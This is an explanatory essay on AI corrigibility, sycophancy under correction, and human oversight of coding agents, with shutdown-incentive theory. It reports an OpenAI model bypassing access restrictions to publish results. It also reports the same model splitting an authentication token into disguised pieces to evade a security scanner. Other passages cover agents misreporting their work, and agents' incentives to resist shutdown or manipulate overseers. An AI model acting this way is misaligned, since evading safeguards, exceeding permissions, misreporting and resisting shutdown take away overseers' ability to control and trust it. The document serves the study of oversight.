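Here a is the model's accuracy before any objection. The overseer objects to a share h of the model's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, and the model accepts a share c of right objections and a share k of wrong ones. Objections raise accuracy only while a is below hc / (hc + fk). With this overseer, the limit is 87.5% for a model that accepts every objection and 96.9% for the selective one. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective to benefit from the same overseer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) derives this rule for the simpler case in which the user challenges every answer.

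Unlike ANOLE, which could weigh each of a user's answers against the others, a chatbot often has to judge a single objection by itself.

### From "are you sure?" to counting both directions

In the FlipFlop experiment (Philippe Laban and colleagues, 2023), a user challenged a model's answer with questions such as "are you sure?". Across ten models and seven tasks, models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to training, because human raters and the reward models trained on their choices favoured agreeable answers over correct ones.

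The 46% figure combines harmful changes with helpful ones. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counted them separately and used objections of four strengths, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to a made-up citation. Bare objections produced the most changes from wrong to right, while made-up citations produced the most from right to wrong.

The results also depend on how the objection is worded. Gupta and colleagues added a named answer, as in "I think the answer is B", to objections that were otherwise the same. In five tests on small open models, this raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B accepted over 95% of the right answers that users named in this way, but its results with wrong answers make that figure less impressive.

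### What current models do

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already answered, once with a line of pushback added and once without, and asked for the answer again each time. The difference in how often the model changed its answer shows the effect of the pushback, excluding changes it would have made anyway.

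One set of questions consisted of 240 short moral stories, and the model had to say whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The table shows how much two kinds of pushback raised the rate of change, in percentage points:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
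| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the ten models in the main comparison, giving way to an opinion was almost uncorrelated with giving way to a dispute. Sonnet 5 would look much more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 in a test that used only opinions, but less sycophantic in a test that used only disputes. Opus 5 didn't give way even on stories where its repeated answers had varied.

Models were generally more likely to change their answers when they were unsure. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's own answers were most divided, the opposite opinion raised the rate at which it changed its answer by 92 percentage points. The increase was still 17.5 points on stories where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed.

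The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so they can't show whether a change was an improvement. For that, Huang and Zhang gave six of the models an arithmetic task: follow two counters through a series of updates and say whether one of them ends above a threshold. With only two possible answers, giving up a wrong one always means switching to the right one. Selectivity is then the rate at which a model gives up wrong answers minus the rate at which it gives up right ones:

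| Model | User states the opposite answer | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +51.1 points | +65.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −16.5 points | Not given here |

When a user stated the opposite of its answer, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so it would have been more accurate if the user had said nothing.

The two models differed in whether they redid the calculation. Without pushback, 15% of Sonnet 4.6's replies showed numerical working. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, that share rose to 70–91%, and 85–94% of the replies with working ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without any visible calculation. When the user stated the opposite answer, it switched to that answer in 98% of the replies that contained no working.

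Written working can also keep a model from correcting a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with prepared derivations, some correct and some with an error in one round. When the answers were disputed in two different ways, the model gave up the correct derivations in 6% and 4% of replies, but corrected the faulty ones in only 57% and 38%. A repeat with new problems did not clearly show that written working protects correct derivations.

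These results cover one kind of arithmetic, and most of the models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum. Haiku 4.5 might do better if it had to work through the problem before replying.

Other tests also suggest that accepting right corrections and resisting wrong ones are separate abilities. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) gave seven assistants right and wrong suggestions and found that an assistant's willingness to change its answer doesn't imply that it distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones. In *EchoBench* (2025), a test of models that read medical images, Qwen-VL-Plus followed wrong suggestions 79% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet when a user stated the right answer after two vaguer objections, Qwen-VL-Plus corrected only 8% of its initial errors, compared with 25% for Claude. The last two figures exclude errors that the models had already corrected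 after the vaguer objections.

Developers' own scores may not separate the ability to resist wrong corrections from the ability to accept right ones. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave average scores of 1.60 to Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 to Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The audit counts unprompted excessive praise, agreement and contrition, so a good score doesn't show that a model would accept a right correction.

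### Room to reconsider

Lee tested whether the length of the reply affects how a model handles an objection. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user always replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write up to a fixed number of tokens, or word fragments, before giving a final answer. The table shows some of the results:

| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
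|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3 4B, science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

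When allowed a full reply, the Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, while the rate at which they gave up right answers changed much less. Random switching can't explain this, because the models corrected more than a third of their mistakes. Each question had four options, so a model that abandoned every wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right only a third of the time.

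OLMo-2 corrected wrong answers at almost three times the rate at which it gave up right ones. Its accuracy still seems to have fallen, although the drop could be due to chance. It had answered 76.6% of the science questions correctly at first, so it had more than three times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. Its break-even accuracy, the starting accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel out, was 74.2%.

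*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result from conversational question answering, where challenges without new information led models to abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. The type of question may partly explain the difference, because a model that doubts its answer to a multiple-choice question has only three others to consider. A challenge may therefore be more useful when the model has a practical way to find a better answer.

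### Training models to accept and resist

Reducing sycophancy can make a model harder to correct. Lee shifted Qwen3 4B's internal activations in a direction associated with keeping its answer. At one setting, the share of right answers the model gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy didn't change. The models in this test had to answer immediately.

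Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested and trained both abilities in four small open models. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it was wrong, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. These were the average rates before training:

| Model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
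|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 points |

The two Llama models gave in to a wrong claim more often than they used good evidence. All four models made fewer corrections when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion.

The difference is only a rough measure of selectivity, because only the right corrections came with evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a more balanced design, in which the user can support right or wrong answers with the same kinds of justification and citation.

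Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure lowered its rate of giving up right answers on a fact-checking task by 32.9 points, but also lowered its use of the reference notes by 53.7 points. Training it only to accept evidence raised its use of notes on mathematics problems by 15 points, but also raised its rate of giving up right answers by 11.7 points.

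Training on both kinds of example worked better, but not for every model. Averaged over the four sets of questions, the difference between the two rates improved by about 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 14 points for Gemma 3 4B. It worsened by about 6 points for Qwen3 8B, which was the most selective at the start. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the joint training did not improve both abilities.

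An earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), had more encouraging results. Training models both to resist and to accept persuasion consistently improved both abilities, while training only one tended to harm the other.

RL²F training is one-sided too, since its hints follow only wrong answers. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov and colleagues left open whether it encourages sycophancy and reported no test of this. It is unclear whether anyone has tested it since. The harm from one-sided training in the other two studies is a reason for concern, but it doesn't settle the question, because RL²F rewards reaching the right answer rather than agreeing with the teacher. A direct test would compare how a model responds to objections before and after RL²F training, both when its answers are right and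 when they are wrong.

### Corrections of fact and corrections of aim

In the cases so far, the person could be wrong about the answer, but many corrections concern what the person wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good, and the user is hardly mistaken about wanting a vegan one. This is a correction of aim, and the user usually has the authority to make it. If the same user insists that dried pasta takes an hour to boil, that is a correction of fact, and it is false even though the user has the authority to decide what to cook.

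Such personal requests may be common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model classify feedback from real conversations by whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% of the feedback met that criterion. Some of the rest may not have been corrections of aim, but tests built on exam questions probably miss much of what people ask models to change.

A model should accept right corrections about facts and resist wrong ones, but it should normally accept nearly all corrections about aims. Training it to resist corrections could do harm if it starts to resist those about aims too, for example by defending its first recipe when the user asks for a different diet.

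A single correction can also combine an aim with a factual mistake. Someone might say, "Use butter instead of oil, so that it's vegan." Butter isn't vegan, so following the instruction would defeat its purpose. A good reply would keep the aim and point out the mistake. A user's authority over aims has limits too. A customer can tell a shop's chatbot which product they want, but they can't change the refund policy by correcting the chatbot.

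### Arguing before complying

A person may have the final say even when the dispute is about a fact. For example, an author can insist on a date in their own book even if the model editing it believes the date is wrong. The model could make the change without comment, or it could explain its disagreement first and make the change if the author still wants it.

If the model explains itself first, the overseer can withdraw a bad correction. In the example with 16 objections, suppose the model's explanations lead the overseer to withdraw 80% of the wrong objections and 10% of the right ones. Accuracy then reaches 94.5%, the same as with the selective model, but the overseer has made every decision.

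A model can also produce convincing explanations for wrong answers. If its explanations lead the overseer to withdraw half of the right objections and half of the wrong ones, accuracy is only 89%. Explanations also take time to read, and people may stop correcting a model if it answers every correction with an argument.

Simple deference is more predictable. People can see their corrections take effect without having to persuade the model, and they don't have to rely on its judgement of its own answers. Lee's results suggest that such judgement can be a weak guide. Lee used a predictor of whether the first answer was right to decide when a model should keep that answer. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3 4B and 1.0 for Qwen3 8B, while perfect knowledge of which first answers were right would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points.

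However, a model that always defers also follows the overseer's wrong corrections, which is how accuracy fell to 88% in the example. It gives no warning when it has good evidence against a correction, and the overseer learns nothing from its agreement, since it would have agreed whether or not the correction was right.

It seems better for a model to argue briefly and then comply when there is time to read its explanation and the change is easy to reverse. If someone tells a robot to stop, it should stop first and explain later. In either case, the model can comply without claiming that it now agrees.

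The experiments above can't show which approach works better with people, because they score only the model's final answer. A model that objected but adopted the correction would get the same score as one that adopted it without objecting. The wording of a reply can also be a poor guide to whether the model changed its answer. In one of Lee's tests, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

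## People approving, interrupting and redirecting software agents

When a chatbot abandons a correct answer, the mistake does no harm until someone acts on it. But a software agent edits files, runs commands and sends messages by itself, so a person may have only seconds to correct it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment on whether a person could prevent every serious mistake while a machine learned by trial and error.

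### Blocking actions in simple games

They used three Atari games and declared one outcome in each to be a catastrophe. Training then had three stages:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocks the action and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions.
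3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | 50 times fewer deaths per frame, but not zero |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

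Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looked unlike its other images. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Some of the Blocker's failures were therefore probably caused by wrong labels.

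A comparison agent that received large penalties for catastrophic actions, but was not blocked from taking them, kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the agent probably forgot the correction because, once it avoided the bottom of the screen, it no longer received penalties for going there.

### What it costs to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker with a simple formula:

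C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about 4.4 hours.

An untrained agent makes mistakes often, so examples of them accumulate quickly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at that stage would take about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for a year or more.

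Better agents therefore take more human time to supervise in this way, because the person watches for longer between mistakes. The formula also assumes that the person stays equally alert throughout. The two researchers who supervised the agents watched for only a few hours, in games they had slowed down for the purpose.

### From approving each action to stepping in

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Users could approve all actions automatically instead, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users:

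| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares people who have had fewer than 50 sessions with those who have had about 750. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The drivers in Kelly and colleagues' experiment supervised a car in much the same way. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, so the comparison doesn't show how individual users' habits change.

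Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correction. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or correcting something in 32% of cases, and that they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they already had what they needed. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

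People seem to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### The limits of attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

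In a controlled experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with a coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed six that they stopped. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team users.

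Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. A developer protecting a real database might review requests more carefully. But the testers did worse with each additional batch of requests, which is consistent with repetition reducing attention, and developers face the same repetition.

The automated check does a similar job to Saunders and colleagues' Blocker and can also miss things. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had designed to get past it. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. The person's attention therefore matters most in the sessions where the agent has been blocked most often.

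People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan raises questions about what the user wants, and users can often answer these better than questions about a command. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Reviewing plans is therefore probably a better use of attention than reviewing individual commands, although an agent with a good plan can still run a dangerous command.

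### What follows when developers object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected records of almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its output in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had finished its turn. About 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved work. These developers were early adopters, and a language model labelled their messages, so the exact rates may not hold for other users.

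*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined sessions from this project with a larger collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal change to a single database column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 23% of episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. False reports are a particular problem for oversight because reading a report is much quicker than checking the code.

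Only 9.33% of the episodes ended with a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions followed an explicit correction by the developer. The 9.33% isn't the success rate of corrections, because a developer may have fixed the problem by hand, which wouldn't appear in the log. The 91.49% partly reflects the method. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer had objected to it, so faults that the agent noticed and fixed by itself would mostly be missing.

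They also found that problems persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same repository, the shared store for a project's code. *TellOnce* (2026) describes how an agent can acknowledge a correction, or even repeat the rule in its plan, and still fail to apply it. In its tests of six models, agents without stored rules satisfied only 31.6% of the user preferences that applied.

When an agent gets into trouble, some supervisors are much better able to help than others. Anthropic's study of expertise covered about 400,000 sessions. When a session ran into errors, failed tests or user complaints, it ended in verified success 4% of the time if the user was a novice at the task and 15% of the time if the user was an expert. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, while users at other levels abandoned 5% to 7%. However, Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the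 user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

Tests with simulated users suggest that more capable agents need less correction but still find it difficult to work with a user. In *SWE-Together* (2026), agents that performed better also received fewer corrections. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), simulated users revealed their requirements gradually and asked for revisions, which roughly halved the share of tasks the strongest models solved. The simulated users in *SWE-Together* couldn't interrupt an agent during a turn, so that test doesn't show whether a timely interruption would have helped.

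### Twice the output, less human review

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can review before it joins the shared code. The review is a second chance to correct the agent's work, after the developer who directed the agent has accepted it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026:

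| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

AI use probably didn't cause all of the increase in output. He and colleagues' main estimate, which accounts for company-wide changes from month to month, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

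The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If the shares in the table apply to the same period, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The company merged about the same share of its pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a lot of obviously broken code would probably have led to more reversals.

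The merge rate and the share of pull requests that are reversals are much weaker evidence that review still worked. The merge rate depends partly on how strict the reviewers are, so careless approval would keep it high. A reversal requires someone to notice a fault, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. Developers can also patch a fault instead of undoing the change, and some faults, such as a security hole, may go unnoticed for months. The share of reversals can also fall while their number rises. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before, but pull requests of other kinds increased by a larger factor.

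The flat rates don't show that human review was useless, either. Automated reviewers may have caught faults that people missed, or people may have skipped the safest changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A more direct test would be to plant known faults in pull requests and count how many reviewers find, as the research company did with dangerous commands.

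Reviewers still paid attention to AI-written code. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than human-written ones submitted by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

Review has also declined elsewhere, but unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the review rate for those with such signs was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors account for it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests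 that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

### Two cases from OpenAI

Sometimes a person gives the right instruction and the agent doesn't follow it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. During a test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the public project it was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the project's request, got around the restrictions on outside access and opened a public pull request.

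The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one from the source with less authority. Earlier models had also tried to submit their results but stopped when they met the restrictions, while this one kept trying for an hour. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

In a second case, the same model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected an authentication token, a code that grants access, and blocked the first attempt. The model kept trying to get the solutions. It split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only while its program ran, so that the complete token never appeared in one place. It said openly, in its comments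 to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reads each whole session and can pause it. Checking actions one at a time hadn't been enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can still lead to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI then restored limited access.

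### When a correction comes too late

OpenAI closed the public pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cited it. The leaked information was a useful training method, but a password or medical record would have been just as hard to take back.

A person who notices a mistake only after an irreversible action may prevent the next one but cannot undo this one, so the correction has failed as oversight. To prevent the damage, a person has to notice and respond before the action takes effect. Saunders and colleagues made this possible by slowing the games down and choosing only catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, but a command that deletes a database may finish in less than a second.

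Correcting an agent after a mistake can still teach it something, but it doesn't prevent the damage. When the human overseers in Saunders and colleagues' experiments blocked an action, they prevented a catastrophe and also gave the Blocker, a model trained to imitate their decisions, a training example.

Most agent actions can be undone. The developers Baumann and colleagues studied could object after a turn had ended because code can usually be rewritten or restored. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session of 40 actions would have about a 27% chance of containing at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992⁴⁰).

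One option is to ask people only about irreversible actions. At a rate of 0.8%, that would mean 8 questions per 1,000 actions, which might leave people enough attention to consider each one. Saunders and colleagues proposed a similar filter, but warned that it must either block every new kind of catastrophe or alert a person to it. The filter would also have to recognise irreversible actions before they happen. A pull request, for example, might seem reversible because anyone who opens one can close it again.

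When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out before it could run.

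## Whether accepting corrections makes a system controllable

Controllability is the degree to which corrections can bring a system to the behaviour its overseer wants and keep it there. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model and strengthened the safeguards after the model got around restrictions. That works for any system that people can stop without its cooperation. But Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct unless they cooperate. The controllability of a very capable system would therefore depend partly on how it responds to attempts to correct it.

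Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, such a system:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage;
4. preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

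*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to keep the company from firing them. Most experiments with robots and language models concern only the first item on the list, mainly the part about altering the system.

### A system that helps with its own repair

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the case for optimism in an essay also called *Corrigibility* (2017). Suppose developers try to build a system that shares their values but get those values slightly wrong. If the system simply pursues the values it has, it will tend to preserve the mistake and pass it on to any successors it builds.

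Christiano proposes a system that does what its overseer would want it to do now. Overseers want to know what the system is doing, fix its mistakes and be able to turn it off. A system doesn't need a detailed understanding of people to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to stop. It may be wrong about many of the overseer's other wishes, but it can still predict that the overseer would want those errors corrected, so it helps correct them. The corrected system understands the overseer better and can help more with the next correction.

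Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". Developers would only have to get close enough for the process to start, instead of specifying human values exactly. He also expects systems to make the necessary predictions more accurately as they become more capable. If today's systems can predict that people don't want to be misled, their successors should too.

The argument assumes that training has already produced a system with this disposition. Christiano concedes that the disposition, like anything learned, can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't adequately protect against such failures. He also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then draw extreme conclusions from the same principle once it is more capable. Christiano doubts this because he expects the disposition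 to shape how the system reasons, rather than be a rule it later reconsiders. Neither position rests on experiments.

### Why a goal can be a reason to resist

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that chooses whatever best serves its current goal. If programmers replace that goal, the agent's later actions will serve the new one and usually serve the old one less well. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even without an instinct for survival, and even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

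A simple remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. The reward is hard to set, as an example with invented numbers shows. The agent's work is worth 10, and there is a 30% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can distract them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes some effort and lowers the value of the work to 9. The table shows the average value of each choice:

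| Reward for shutting down | Just work | Distract the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent keeps people away from the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent provokes them into pressing it. The agent leaves them alone only when shutting down is worth about as much as continuing.

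Soares and colleagues therefore examine utility indifference, a method that continually adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same value whether or not someone presses the stop button. This removes the incentives in the table but creates other problems. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because the adjustment makes up for any loss if someone presses it.

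The method also gives an agent an incentive to press its own button when a gamble goes badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, its expected value rises to 10. This is because the adjustment gives the agent what it would have received if nobody had pressed the button, and the button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

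Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception don't solve the problem either. The agent still has a reason to mislead people, and therefore to search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

Christiano replies that the argument does not apply to an agent whose goal includes preferences about how people may change it. His proposed system would be such an agent, since its overseer wants to be able to correct it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training produces a system that aims to be correctable or one that aims at something else and accepts corrections only while they serve that aim.

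Some researchers would remove the competing goal. Max Harms, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, proposes training a system whose only goal is corrigibility, but says that essentially no one has tested the idea. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would help people monitor dangerous capabilities, and that developers could overcome the risk of the system manipulating people into shutting it down.

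### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to benefit a person but is uncertain what the person wants. It can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

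Let the action be worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and let being off be worth 0. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the options compare as follows:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

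Waiting is worth 6 if the person never errs, because they allow the good actions and stop the bad ones. Waiting beats acting when 6 − 10e is more than 2, so e must be below 0.4.

Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the limit on e, the person's error rate, falls to 0.05. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.5, and the robot does better to act at once. In the first case, the robot does better to wait for the same person, because waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2.

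When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only to people it considers less likely to be wrong than it is, so it defers less as it becomes more confident. A larger loss from bad actions can restore some deference. If that loss is 100 instead of 10, and the gain from a good action stays at 10, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

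Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a person who makes mistakes, they describe the robot's belief about the action's value by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then:

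Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

P(C) is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value. The robot has no reason to wait if the person presses the switch at random, because E[π′] is then zero. When approval follows the action's value closely, greater uncertainty gives the robot a stronger reason to wait.

A robot should sometimes act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident about what an adult wants would make the same calculation as the car, and would deny the adult that chance too.

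The calculation also resembles the earlier one for chatbots that receive wrong corrections. With equal stakes, waiting pays when:

(1 − p) h > p f

Here p is the chance that the action is good, h is the share of bad actions that the person stops, and f is the share of good actions that the person stops. The same inequality determines whether objections raise the accuracy of a chatbot that accepts them all. The overseer in the earlier example objected to 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the model was right 90% of the time. The left side is then 0.07 and the right side 0.09, so a robot in the same position would do better to bypass that overseer.

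Making the robot less confident would help preserve the off switch, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies does less useful work. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the robot is wrong about its own uncertainty

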